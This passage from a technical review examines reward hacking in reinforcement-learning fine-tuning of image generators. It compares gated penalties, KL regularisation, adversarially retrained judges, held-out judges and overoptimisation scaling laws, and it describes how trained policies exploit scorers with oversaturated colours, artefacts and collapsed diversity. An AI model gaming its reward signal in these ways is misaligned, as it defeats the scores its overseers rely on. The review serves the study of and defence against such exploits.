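The gate's contribution is unclear because every version of GARDO in the table also has the moving reference. A run that penalised a random 10% of the pictures would show whether selecting them by disagreement matters or whether a light penalty on any small set of pictures is enough. He and colleagues don't report such a run, but they do show examples of pictures the gate selected, which scored high on the reward used in training and very low on other scorers.

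GARDO did better with DiffusionNFT, a training algorithm quite different from GRPO. After 400 steps on the composition reward, plain DiffusionNFT reached an accuracy of 0.94, but its HPSv3 score was only 5.66, compared with 9.70 for the untrained model. With GARDO, accuracy was 0.95 and HPSv3 was 12.17. With a KL penalty on every picture, accuracy was 0.72 and HPSv3 was 11.51 after 400 steps, and 0.90 and 10.04 after three times as many. Diversity still dropped from 21.84 to 14.57 with GARDO.

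### Gating compared with a weighted sum

As a simpler alternative to GARDO, He and colleagues trained a policy on a weighted sum of the same three scorers (0.8 times the text score plus 0.1 times each of the other two), without a KL penalty. This policy learned to write correct text much more slowly than one trained with GARDO.

We can learn little about reward hacking from this comparison, because it consists of reward curves for the text task and includes no held-out quality scores. The weights may also be misleading, because the text score can't exceed 1, while aesthetic ratings run from about 1 to 10. A weight of 0.1 could therefore still give the aesthetic predictor considerable influence. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* recommends training on several rewards to reduce hacking.

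A policy trained on a sum of scores can raise its reward directly by exploiting any one scorer. Under GARDO, fooling a gating scorer such as the aesthetic predictor earns no reward and at most helps an image avoid the penalty, so training pushes the policy much less toward exploiting the gating scorers.

### What a KL penalty costs

In GARDO's table, the ordinary KL penalty produced the best HPSv3 scores, 9.89 and 10.17, but a less accurate policy. Part of the lost accuracy may come from the set-up, because those runs also did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Omitting this division makes the advantages smaller but does not change the penalty, so the penalty has more relative weight. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, a $\beta$ of 0.01 without the division has the same relative weight as 0.05 with it.

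Liu and colleagues kept the division and tuned the penalty in their Flow-GRPO runs, and they lost almost no accuracy. On the text task, accuracy was 0.92 with the penalty and 0.93 without it. The image-quality model DeQA scored the pictures 4.07 before training, 4.06 after training with the penalty, and 3.66 after training without it. Their composition run matched GARDO's accuracy of 0.95, but it took 5,600 steps according to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, while GARDO needed 2,000. So GARDO's main advantage over a well-tuned penalty is probably speed.

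*Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) omits the KL penalty from most experiments because it slows training, but keeps it for the composition reward, where omitting it made the results worse. *iADD* (2026) finds that a KL penalty makes training more robust to reward hacking but gives a poorer balance of reward and diversity than its own method without one.

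A penalty can also prevent the policy from learning things the starting model could not do. He et al. trained generators to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten. The starting model succeeded 1% of the time. Training with a penalty of $\beta = 0.04$ raised this to 9%, training without a penalty to 28%, and GARDO to 38%.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* argues that a KL penalty only delays hacking. Runs with and without the penalty produced images with similar faults when they reached similar rewards. Flow-GRPO's results suggest otherwise, since image quality differed greatly between runs with and without the penalty at equal accuracy. However, accuracy has a ceiling, and the unpenalised run may have kept drifting after reaching it.

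Choosing the strength of the penalty also takes a lot of compute. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) tried eight values from 0.1 to 50, and each run took 32 GPU-hours. With PickScore as the reward, Stable Diffusion XL made good pictures at 10, but the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1.

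Jena and colleagues also object that the penalty applies equally to all denoising steps, although the early steps determine what kind of picture emerges and the late ones fill in detail. Their alternative, which needs no extra training, starts generating each picture with the original model and gradually shifts to the trained one. In a study with 36 participants, people preferred the results to those of ordinary DRaFT training for both diversity and quality.

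Others change the form of the penalty. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that an adaptive penalty reduced the number of blank white backgrounds under DiffusionNFT. Liu, He and Li describe DDRL, which compares the policy with real training data instead of a reference model and penalises it for assigning low probability to such data.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that keeping a language model close to its reference model while it learns from stored answers can make reward hacking worse when it later trains on its own answers.

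### Is some reward hacking inevitable?

Jena and colleagues offer a proof that reward hacking is inevitable, but it applies to training without regularisation. If nothing but the expected reward counts, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring picture for each prompt:

$$p(x \mid c) = \delta(x - x^*), \qquad x^* = \arg\max_x r(x, c)$$

A policy gets the highest average score by always making the single highest-scoring picture, because making any other picture would lower the average. Jena and colleagues call this loss of variety "reward hacking". It would happen even with a perfect scorer, though the one remaining picture would then be excellent. The proof therefore doesn't show whether quality falls.

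Jena and colleagues point out that randomly switching off parts of a scorer, as Clark and colleagues did, just creates a new reward with its own highest-scoring picture. The same is true of combining an ensemble's scores with an average, a minimum or a variance penalty. Combining scorers can make the highest-scoring picture a better one, but only something outside the reward, such as a KL penalty or a diversity term, stops the model from producing that picture every time.

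With a KL penalty, the optimum keeps some variety but still favours overrated pictures by a factor of $e^{\Delta R/\beta}$, so the penalty reduces the effect of a scorer's errors without removing it. The proof doesn't show whether true quality ends up below the starting point, which depends on the scorer and on $\beta$.

### Errors that every scorer shares

Disagreement can't reveal an exploit that fools all the scorers alike. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for any group of judges. In simplified form, they write judge $j$'s score for an answer $a$ as

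$$r_j(a) = q(a) + e_j(a)$$

where $q$ is the true quality and $e_j$ the judge's error. Now add any amount $h(a)$ to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error. All the scores stay exactly the same. If every scorer overrates glossy pictures by 0.2, the scores look just as they would if glossy pictures really were 0.2 better and the scorers made no mistake. No calculation on the scores alone can tell these two cases apart, so detecting the error takes evidence from outside the ensemble.

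Shared errors also limit what averaging can do. If the errors of $J$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth only

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab measured about 1.5 for a panel of four language-model judges, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56. At that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The measurement may be too pessimistic, because it used another learned judge as the standard of quality, and noise in the standard looks exactly like an error that all the judges share.

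They also used five judges to choose among 32 answers to school maths problems with known answers. Averaging picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the test problems, the minimum and the variance penalty for 10.8%, and the best single judge for 7.5%. None of the other rules differed reliably from averaging. The model that wrote the answers was very weak and got only 3% of them right, so the test had little power to distinguish the rules. Still, the result is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' view that having several judges matters more than how their scores are combined.

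GARDO can miss a flaw that raises the trained reward without lowering the picture's rank on the other two scorers. Visible artefacts may be such a flaw, since Hong and colleagues found them in the output of generators trained on a variety of reward models. But a text reader and an aesthetic predictor do different jobs, so an exploit of one is not especially likely to work on the other. The gate is less reliable in another experiment, where He and colleagues trained the larger generator Flux on HPSv2. ImageReward learned from the same kind of human choices as HPSv2, and adversarial images transfer most easily between models with similar training, so an exploit of HPSv2 could well raise ImageReward's score too and pass through the gate without a penalty.

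## Retraining the judge against reference images

Comparing a policy's output with reference images known to be good can reveal an error that all the scorers share. If a scorer rates the output above images that people would clearly prefer, the scorer is probably wrong.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-GRPO, a training method based on this idea. It keeps Flow-GRPO's loop but lets the judge's weights change. The policy is Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), and another generator, Qwen-Image, supplies eight reference pictures for each prompt.

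### When and how the judge changes

In the first version, PickScore is the judge. The program tracks its average score for generated pictures and for reference pictures, and retrains it whenever

$$\bar r_{\text{gen}} > \bar r_{\text{ref}}$$

Retraining lowers the loss

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big[\log R_\phi(x_r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x_g}\big[\log\big(1 - R_\phi(x_g)\big)\big]$$

where $x_r$ is a reference picture, $x_g$ a generated one, $\phi$ the judge's trainable weights and $R_\phi$ its score, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge gives a reference picture 0.4 and a generated one 0.7, the loss is 2.12. At 0.6 and 0.5 it is 1.20. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other, use the same loss.

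Training updates only the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder, at one-sixtieth of the generator's learning rate, so the judge probably keeps most of what it learned from human choices.

Because the trigger compares averages, it can miss a trick that appears in only some pictures. Suppose the reference pictures average 22. In a group of 16, twelve pictures score 21 and four score 24 because of a trick. The group averages 21.75, so the judge isn't retrained and GRPO reinforces the trick. Retraining would start only if at least six of the 16 pictures had the trick.

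The trigger also can't distinguish a trick from a real improvement. If the policy became better than Qwen-Image, the judge would learn to score the policy's images lower.

### A small head on frozen DINO features

The second version replaces PickScore with DINOv2. DINOv2's own weights stay frozen, and only a small classifier on top of them, called a head, learns to separate reference pictures from generated ones. DINOv2 produces one feature vector for the whole picture and one for each small patch. The head $h$ scores both kinds:

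$$R(x) = 0.7\, h(f_{\text{whole}}) + 0.3\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \in S} h(f_j)$$

where $S$ is a random selection of $n$ patches. The whole-picture term covers content and structure, and the patch term covers texture and detail. The head trains on a hinge loss, which for a pair of pictures is

$$\max\big(0,\, 1 - h(f_{\text{ref}})\big) + \max\big(0,\, 1 + h(f_{\text{gen}})\big)$$

The loss is zero once the reference image scores at least 1 and the generated one at most −1, so pairs that the head already separates well stop influencing its training. This version has no trigger, and the head gets ten updates for every generator update.

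### Rewards for written text

A text reader measures only whether the lettering is right. Training it to prefer reference pictures would give it a different job, so Mao and colleagues leave it alone and add a second term:

$$R = \lambda\, R_{\text{text}}(x_g, c) + (1 - \lambda)\, \text{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}(x_g, x_r)$$

The second term is the CLIP similarity between the generated picture and a reference picture for the same prompt. This reintroduces a frozen scorer, which small pixel changes can fool almost completely when it compares pictures. The reference picture gives the policy a sensible target but doesn't make CLIP more robust. CLIP also responds strongly to written words, and the reference picture presumably contains the requested words, so this term may partly reward the lettering a second time.

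### What people preferred

Twelve experts compared pairs of pictures on aesthetics, match to the prompt, and quality, defined as coherent structure without distortions. Each comparison between two models covered 100 prompts, and three experts judged each pair.

| Adv-GRPO trained on | Compared with | Criterion | Adv-GRPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, retrained | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | quality | 70.0% |
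| Text reader and CLIP | Flow-GRPO on the text reader | aesthetics | 85.3% |
| PickScore, retrained | SD3 | aesthetics | 72.6% |
| Text reader and CLIP | SD3 | match to prompt | 77.6% |
| DINO head | SD3 | aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINO head | Flow-GRPO on DINO similarity | quality | 66.3% |
| DINO head | Flow-GRPO on DINO similarity | aesthetics | 75.2% |
| DINO head | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | quality | 93.5% |

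(The paper's introduction gives the 70% as a result for aesthetics, but its results section and abstract assign it to quality.)

The first two rows are good evidence because both methods scored nearly the same on the original task. PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.78 with Adv-GRPO and to 22.82 with Flow-GRPO, and text accuracy was 0.91 for both, so Adv-GRPO's advantage doesn't come from optimising the score less.

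However, those rows compare Adv-GRPO with policies that their reward had already damaged. Against untrained SD3, the policy trained on the retrained PickScore won on aesthetics but lost on quality, and the text policy lost slightly on aesthetics. If the experts' quality judgments are the true reward, the PickScore run is still a milder form of reward hacking. Mao and colleagues acknowledge the remaining bias and say it is why they tried DINO. The policy trained with DINO beat SD3 on all three criteria.

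The comparison with plain DINO similarity is the closest test of the retraining itself, since both runs use DINO features and reference pictures. But plain similarity gives high scores to copies of one particular picture, including its layout, while the head gives them to any image that resembles the reference pictures in general. A comparison with a head trained once and then frozen would have isolated the effect of retraining.

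Adv-GRPO also did better than Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty, which reached a PickScore of only 21.84 and a text accuracy of 0.80. That penalty was probably too strong, because Flow-GRPO's own tuned penalty barely reduced accuracy on the text task.

### What the reference pictures bring with them

Qwen-Image is a newer generator than SD3, so some of the improvement may come from SD3 learning to imitate it. Reinforcement learning seems to help beyond that, since the experts preferred the DINO version to ordinary fine-tuning more than 70% of the time on both aesthetics and quality.

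The policy also picks up the style of the reference pictures. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, SD3 began producing anime-style images, and science-fiction references had a similar effect. They present this as a useful application, but it also means the policy can copy Qwen-Image's tendencies along with its quality. A different reference set doesn't need to be large, since 200 pictures gave about the same DINO similarity as 1,000.

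The cap on quality follows from the mathematics of discriminators. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, use the standard result that the best possible discriminator gives a picture the score

$$D^*(x) = \frac{q(x)}{q(x) + p(x)}$$

where $q$ is how likely the picture is among the references and $p$ how likely the generator is to make it. A picture twice as likely among the references scores 2/3. A picture better than anything in the reference distribution has a $q$ near zero, so it scores near zero too. Once the two distributions match, every picture scores 1/2 and the policy has nothing left to learn. A real judge with limited capacity and few references won't enforce this exactly, but it pushes in that direction.

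*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a different reference image for some exploits, the picture that the frozen starting model makes for the same prompt. Comparing the two pictures exposes unwanted drift that is hard to recognise in a single picture, and it doesn't import another generator's style, but the reference gives no example of a better picture. For flaws that are obvious without a comparison, such as unrequested garbled text, the method checks each picture directly.

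### Instability and shifting scores

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *FAIL* how two models trained against each other can become unstable. They fine-tuned the generator FLUX.1-dev to imitate 13,000 pictures made by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one per prompt. The judge was usually a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-2B, which they kept retraining to tell the two generators' pictures apart.

The version that used only the judge's scores improved quickly, within about 50 steps, but collapsed after 450. Leaving out the images that had drifted furthest from the starting model let it run for 800 steps. The version that followed the judge's gradient improved more slowly but was still improving at 2,000 steps. It was the more stable of the two, although following the gradient is usually riskier when the judge is frozen.

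Both versions started from a model already fine-tuned on the Gemini pictures. Without this fine-tuning, score-only training could collapse within roughly 100 steps. Such training does not always collapse, since Adv-GRPO also uses only scores and converged within about 1,000 steps. In *AdvDMD*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to generators that need only a few sampling steps. They found the judge's rewards unstable and poorly calibrated early in training, and delayed most of the reinforcement learning until the generator and the judge had both improved.

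Retraining the judge also makes scores from different steps incomparable. A score of 0.6 at step 900 may be harder to reach than the same score at step 100. This doesn't harm GRPO, which compares pictures within a group scored by one version of the judge. But a rising reward curve no longer indicates progress, so measuring progress requires a fixed judge.

Mao and colleagues report that the generated pictures outscored the reference pictures throughout training, but this result is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced the scores. If it was the judge they were retraining, the PickScore trigger was active for practically the whole run and retraining never made the judge score the references higher again, which would be far from the balance between generator and judge that they describe. If it was the original PickScore, we can't tell from the scores whether the retraining worked.

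### The same judge, frozen and retrained

Ma and colleagues also ran a comparison that Adv-GRPO lacks. They trained a judge of the same design on the same Gemini pictures, then froze it and used it as the reward. These runs did not use HPSv3. UniGen tests how well pictures follow their prompts.

| Training | Steps | UniGen | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | – | 58.22 | 9.28 |
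| Frozen judge, gradient | 50 | 59.76 | 10.18 |
| Frozen judge, gradient | 400 | 57.97 | 8.90 |
| Retrained judge, gradient | 400 | 62.17 | 10.82 |
| Frozen judge, scores only | 50 | 55.81 | 8.03 |
| Retrained judge, scores only | 400 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

The frozen judge's reward kept rising while both outside measures fell. This result is the best evidence for Adv-GRPO's central claim, since the data and the judge's design stayed the same. Retraining the judge also took little time, about one second of a training step lasting 53 to 92 seconds.

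They then combined the retrained judge with a frozen HPSv3:

| Reward | UniGen, gradient | HPSv3, gradient | UniGen, scores only | HPSv3, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen HPSv3 | 58.50 | 12.21 | 61.27 | 12.56 |
| Retrained judge | 62.17 | 10.82 | 64.75 | 11.41 |
| Both | 60.88 | 12.94 | 64.27 | 11.75 |

Ma and colleagues describe the gradient run on HPSv3 alone as reward hacking. Its UniGen score was well below that of the retrained judge, though no lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. The stronger evidence is that its images became oversaturated and developed unnatural fine-grained artefacts. Adding the retrained judge largely removed both problems.

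In the score-only runs, adding the judge lowered HPSv3 and raised UniGen, as expected if the judge closed off exploits. In the gradient runs, adding the judge raised both scores, so it may also have improved the optimisation. The HPSv3 score of 12.94 is not evidence for or against quality, because HPSv3 was part of the reward.

In *FAIL*, DINO was the weakest of three judges when training used the judge's gradient, but not when it used only the judge's scores, as Adv-GRPO does. With the gradient, a DINOv3 judge gave a UniGen score of 60.65, compared with 62.17 for the Qwen judge and 62.70 for one built from FLUX itself. Ma and colleagues suggest that DINO's gradient is easier to exploit and that DINO can't read the prompt. With scores only, the choice of judge made little difference, with FLUX reaching 63.33, DINO 64.23 and Qwen 64.75.

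Retraining the judge can't supply abilities the generator lacks. FLUX's text-rendering score on UniGen rose from 32.18 to 52.87 but stayed far below Qwen-Image's 76.14. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to FLUX's original training.

### When a frozen judge is enough

Beltran-Velez and colleagues got good results from a judge that they trained only once. It is a simple head on frozen features that learns to separate real pictures from those of the starting model, $p_{\text{base}}$. Its reward estimates

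$$r(x) = \log \frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}$$

With a KL penalty of strength 1, the optimal policy under this reward is $p_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{r(x)} = q(x)$, the distribution of real pictures. For the image generator SiT, FID fell from 9.38 to 2.62. Scores from preference models also improved, although training never used those models.

In theory, the KL penalty makes a single round of judge training sufficient. The judge has learned how real pictures differ from the starting model's, and the penalty keeps the policy close enough to that model for the comparison to stay relevant. A policy that can move away freely soon makes pictures unlike those the judge was trained on, which is why Adv-GRPO has to keep retraining its judge. Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward is also fixed before the policy is trained, but without a guarantee that one round is enough.

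The method corrects only what the frozen features capture and leaves everything else as it was in the starting model. Adv-GRPO's DINO head has the same limit. If a malformed hand and a normal one have the same DINO features, retraining the head cannot make it distinguish them.

### Scoring whole batches

A judge that scores pictures one at a time can give full marks to the same good picture over and over. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, used FID as the reward instead, because it compares whole sets of pictures. For a single feature, FID reduces to

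$$(\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{gen}})^2 + (\sigma_{\text{real}} - \sigma_{\text{gen}})^2$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If real pictures have a standard deviation of 2, a generator that always makes the same picture pays a penalty of 4 even when that picture is perfectly average.

Calculating FID normally takes about 50,000 images, so Li and colleagues keep a set of 5,000 generated images and replace 50 at a time with new ones of the same classes. The reward for all 50 is the updated set's negative FID. Every ten steps, they regenerate the whole set with the current policy.

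FID for SiT fell 30%, from 8.30 to 5.77. The same distance measured in DINOv2 features, which the reward did not use, fell by 28%, so the improvement wasn't specific to the scorer. Training on ImageReward until its score levelled off raised FID to 34.26 and produced near-identical pictures with strange rainbow patterns. Comparing the two runs on FID favours the run trained on FID, but the collapse was also visible in the pictures. The gains from the batch reward largely disappeared when the trained model used the noise-free sampler that people normally use to generate pictures.

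When 50 pictures share one reward, a flawed picture also gets rewarded for the quality of the others. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) gives each picture its own reward, based on how much FID changes when that picture is left out. *AdaGen* (2026) instead trains a judge alongside the policy, partly because such a judge can score each picture immediately.

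Li and colleagues' results are evidence for using good pictures as an anchor but not for retraining the judge, because the network behind FID stays frozen. Their anchor also consists of real photographs, so it doesn't import another generator's style. Adv-GRPO's judge might still discourage repetition indirectly, because if the policy makes one picture too often, $p(x)$ rises and the ideal discriminator's score for that picture falls. None of the three criteria in Mao and colleagues' human study measured variety, so it is unclear whether this happened.

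## What a judge kept out of training can show

A held-out judge is a scorer or a panel of people that evaluates the results of training but is not used to train the model or to choose which version to keep. If the training score rises while the held-out judge's score falls, the policy has probably found something that only the training scorer rewards. This method became standard after an experiment on language models.

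### The gold-judge experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far a model can optimise a learned reward before its answers get worse. This would have required too many human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised language models against a smaller model's score and measured the results with the gold model.

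They optimised the score by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting model as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With the gold score set to zero at the start, the curves that fitted were

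$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ the later loss. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$.

Take best-of-n with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and returns to its starting value at $d = 5$. The peak corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers. Getting back to the starting value would take about 200 billion, so best-of-n rarely does that much damage in practice. In reinforcement learning $d$ can keep growing for as long as training runs. (The two methods have different constants, so these values of $a$ and $b$ don't carry over.)

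Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less certain, and it can't hold near $d = 0$, where its slope would be infinite.

In the paper's runs, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The paper notes that this result may depend on its settings. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, by contrast, the penalty preserved image quality at equal accuracy.

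The gold score can also lag behind the training score without any exploit. Suppose the training score equals the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, both with an average of zero. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, true quality rises half as fast as the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the falls they observed came mostly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

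### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's choices as the gold judge. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods well, but a plain quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for overoptimisation than for the exact formula.

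The original experiment found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated it with a gold model of 70 billion weights and small models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also proved a limit for a simplified setting. If $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

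$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Beyond a divergence of about $\log(pM)$, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm. In the experiments, the best gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, so it takes many more preferences to allow a little more safe optimisation. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so the rule remains untested for reinforcement learning.

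In *RewardBench 2* (2025), some reward models did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but lagged behind when they supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. These models had a different base model from the policy or were trained on unfamiliar prompts.

### Training on one image scorer and testing on another

In the gold-judge experiment, the gold model's labels defined true quality. Image researchers have no such judge. They usually train on one preference scorer and test on another, which has its own errors.

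Zhang and colleagues call this test cross-reward generalisation. They plot the held-out score against the training score instead of training steps, so that a slow method doesn't look safe just because it has learned less. Their method, TDPO-R, learns a separate reward estimate for each denoising step and periodically resets part of the network that makes the estimates. At the same training score, it had higher held-out scores than DDPO or AlignProp, and the resets helped more than a KL penalty.

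Scores often rise together in such tests. In *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025), training on the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward or PickScore usually raised all three scores and HPSv2 as well. The paper concludes that the generator improved overall, but the same result would appear if the four scorers rewarded the same image features. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) acknowledges that reward models are correlated, partly because they all respond to aesthetics. But it also reports that one method trained on VILA, an aesthetic scorer, clearly lowered VQAScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

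### How well automatic judges agree with people

*Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for testing the scorers themselves, with 550 prompts and 50 pictures per prompt. Three people marked every picture as matching its prompt or not. The figures below give the chance that a scorer ranks a matching picture above a non-matching one for the same prompt. Guessing would give 0.5.

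| Scorer | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

Kim and colleagues' remedy, TextNorm, scores the picture against the real prompt and against similar but wrong ones, such as "three dogs" for "two dogs". It then exponentiates each score and takes the real prompt's share of the total as the reward. If a picture fits the real prompt and three wrong ones equally well, its reward is 1/4, however high the raw score. The version in the table combines ImageReward and PickScore, and Kim and colleagues lightly tuned it on this benchmark, so its lead is probably somewhat overstated.

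Newer judges do better. On three preference benchmarks, *RationalRewards* (2026), a VLM judge that reasons before it scores, beat all the openly available scorers that return only a number. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), automatic pass-or-fail answers matched people's 95.3% of the time. On 117 questions that needed supporting evidence, agreement rose from 68.4% to 91.5% when an added step grounded the VLM's answers in evidence.

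Judges are also better at ranking models than at ranking pictures. The best prompt-matching judge in *WeGenBench* (2026) ranked 16 generators almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but on individual pairs of pictures it scored only 0.75 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Averaging over many pictures cancels random errors, but it doesn't remove an error that a policy has learned to trigger in most of its pictures. None of this agreement data comes from policies trained against the judge.

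Rule-based tests have become less reliable as generators improved. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that GenEval's detector had failed and judged 190 of them correct. A policy that already scores near the top of GenEval can therefore raise its score by making objects easier to detect. The review covered only failures, so it can't show how many bad pictures the detector passed. *DynEval* (2026) reports that GenEval often gives high scores to distorted pictures that people rate low.

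### Judges with a common ancestor

The aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore all build on CLIP, and HPSv2 and PickScore start from the same larger version of it, as Zhang and colleagues note in their appendix. In two of their three main tests, they train on one of these two judges and check with the other, so they can miss an exploit that works on both. Using ImageReward to check a policy trained on the aesthetic predictor is better, because ImageReward builds on BLIP, a different image-and-text model.

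Judges can also share a bias because they were trained on human choices. *Guidance Matters* (2026) demonstrates this without training anything. Most image generators predict the noise in a picture twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference by a factor called the guidance scale. A high scale makes the picture follow the prompt closely but produces harsh, oversaturated colours. For "An astronaut riding a horse", HPSv2's score rose from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.60 at 20, although the picture had started to degrade. ImageReward also favours high scales, despite having a different base model. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor did not steadily favour higher scales in the paper's main test.

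A policy that learns to imitate a high guidance scale would therefore do well on both HPSv2 and ImageReward. One control, which needs little compute, is to raise the untrained model's guidance scale and score its pictures too. If they match the trained policy's held-out score, that score is poor evidence of improvement. *Guidance Matters* applied a similar control to eight guidance methods, including one its researchers had built to exploit the bias, and found that almost all of them had looked better than they were.

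In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on PickScore, and different families of judges disagreed about the result. ImageReward rose from 0.955 to 1.106 and the aesthetic score from 6.56 to 6.92, while HPSv2 stayed level. But colour accuracy on GenEval fell from 0.80 to 0.74, and the pictures had visibly distorted colours and styles, which someone checking only the preference scorers would have missed.

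### Choosing a checkpoint by the held-out score

A judge is no longer held out once someone uses it to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model), a learning rate or a KL penalty. Picking the best of n checkpoints by a judge's score is a form of best-of-n sampling on that judge. This selection optimizes against the judge far less than training does, because there are few checkpoints to choose from, but the winning score is still biased upwards.

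*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) measured how noisy checkpoint scores are. With one picture per prompt, the standard error was about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will on average look 1.54 standard errors better than it is, which is 2.0 points for Stable Diffusion and 3.7 for FLUX. Averaging four pictures per prompt roughly halves this overestimate.

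Scoring more pictures reduces only the noise. If the judge overrates saturated colours, choosing by its score will favour the checkpoint with the most saturated pictures, however many are scored. GARDO's gating scorers influenced training even more directly, yet its results included them as unseen metrics.

Kim and colleagues used each reward model to choose the checkpoint from its own run. This keeps human raters out of the selection, but a better reward model then helps both in training and in choosing when to stop, and the final comparison can't separate the two effects.

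### Damage the judge does not measure

A judge kept out of training can reveal only the problems it measures. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) reports a run in which the held-out ImageReward score rose from 0.84 to 1.12 within 30 steps, while the diversity of the pictures for each prompt, measured with DreamSim, fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward scores one picture at a time, so it can't detect that the pictures have become more alike. The paper reports held-out rewards but doesn't treat them as a measure of reward hacking.

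VLM judges are less reliable on visible defects, which matter most for this subject. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a VLM's ratings correlated with people's at 0.57 to 0.70 across the criteria, about as well as people's ratings correlated with one another. But on defects such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts, the VLM agreed with people less than they agreed among themselves and was consistently too lenient.

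People can also miss damage if they aren't asked about it. The annotators for TextNorm's benchmark judged mainly whether a picture matched its prompt. When Kim and colleagues used TextNorm as the reward for reinforcement learning, the pictures matched their prompts much better but lost quality. They suspect the annotators' focus on matching was the reason. They noticed the loss because people in their final human test were asked about quality separately.

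### How many human comparisons are enough

Human raters are the outermost judge available, though they are still a stand-in for what people want on reflection. They like vivid colours at first glance, for instance. Their larger drawback is the number of ratings needed. To detect a true win rate $p$ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

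independent comparisons, not counting ties.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 51.5% | about 8,700 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 195 |
| 65% | about 85 |
| 70% | about 47 |

The top row shows the preference for the untrained model over DRaFT-LV that PickScore's formula implied. This difference is too small for an ordinary panel to confirm.

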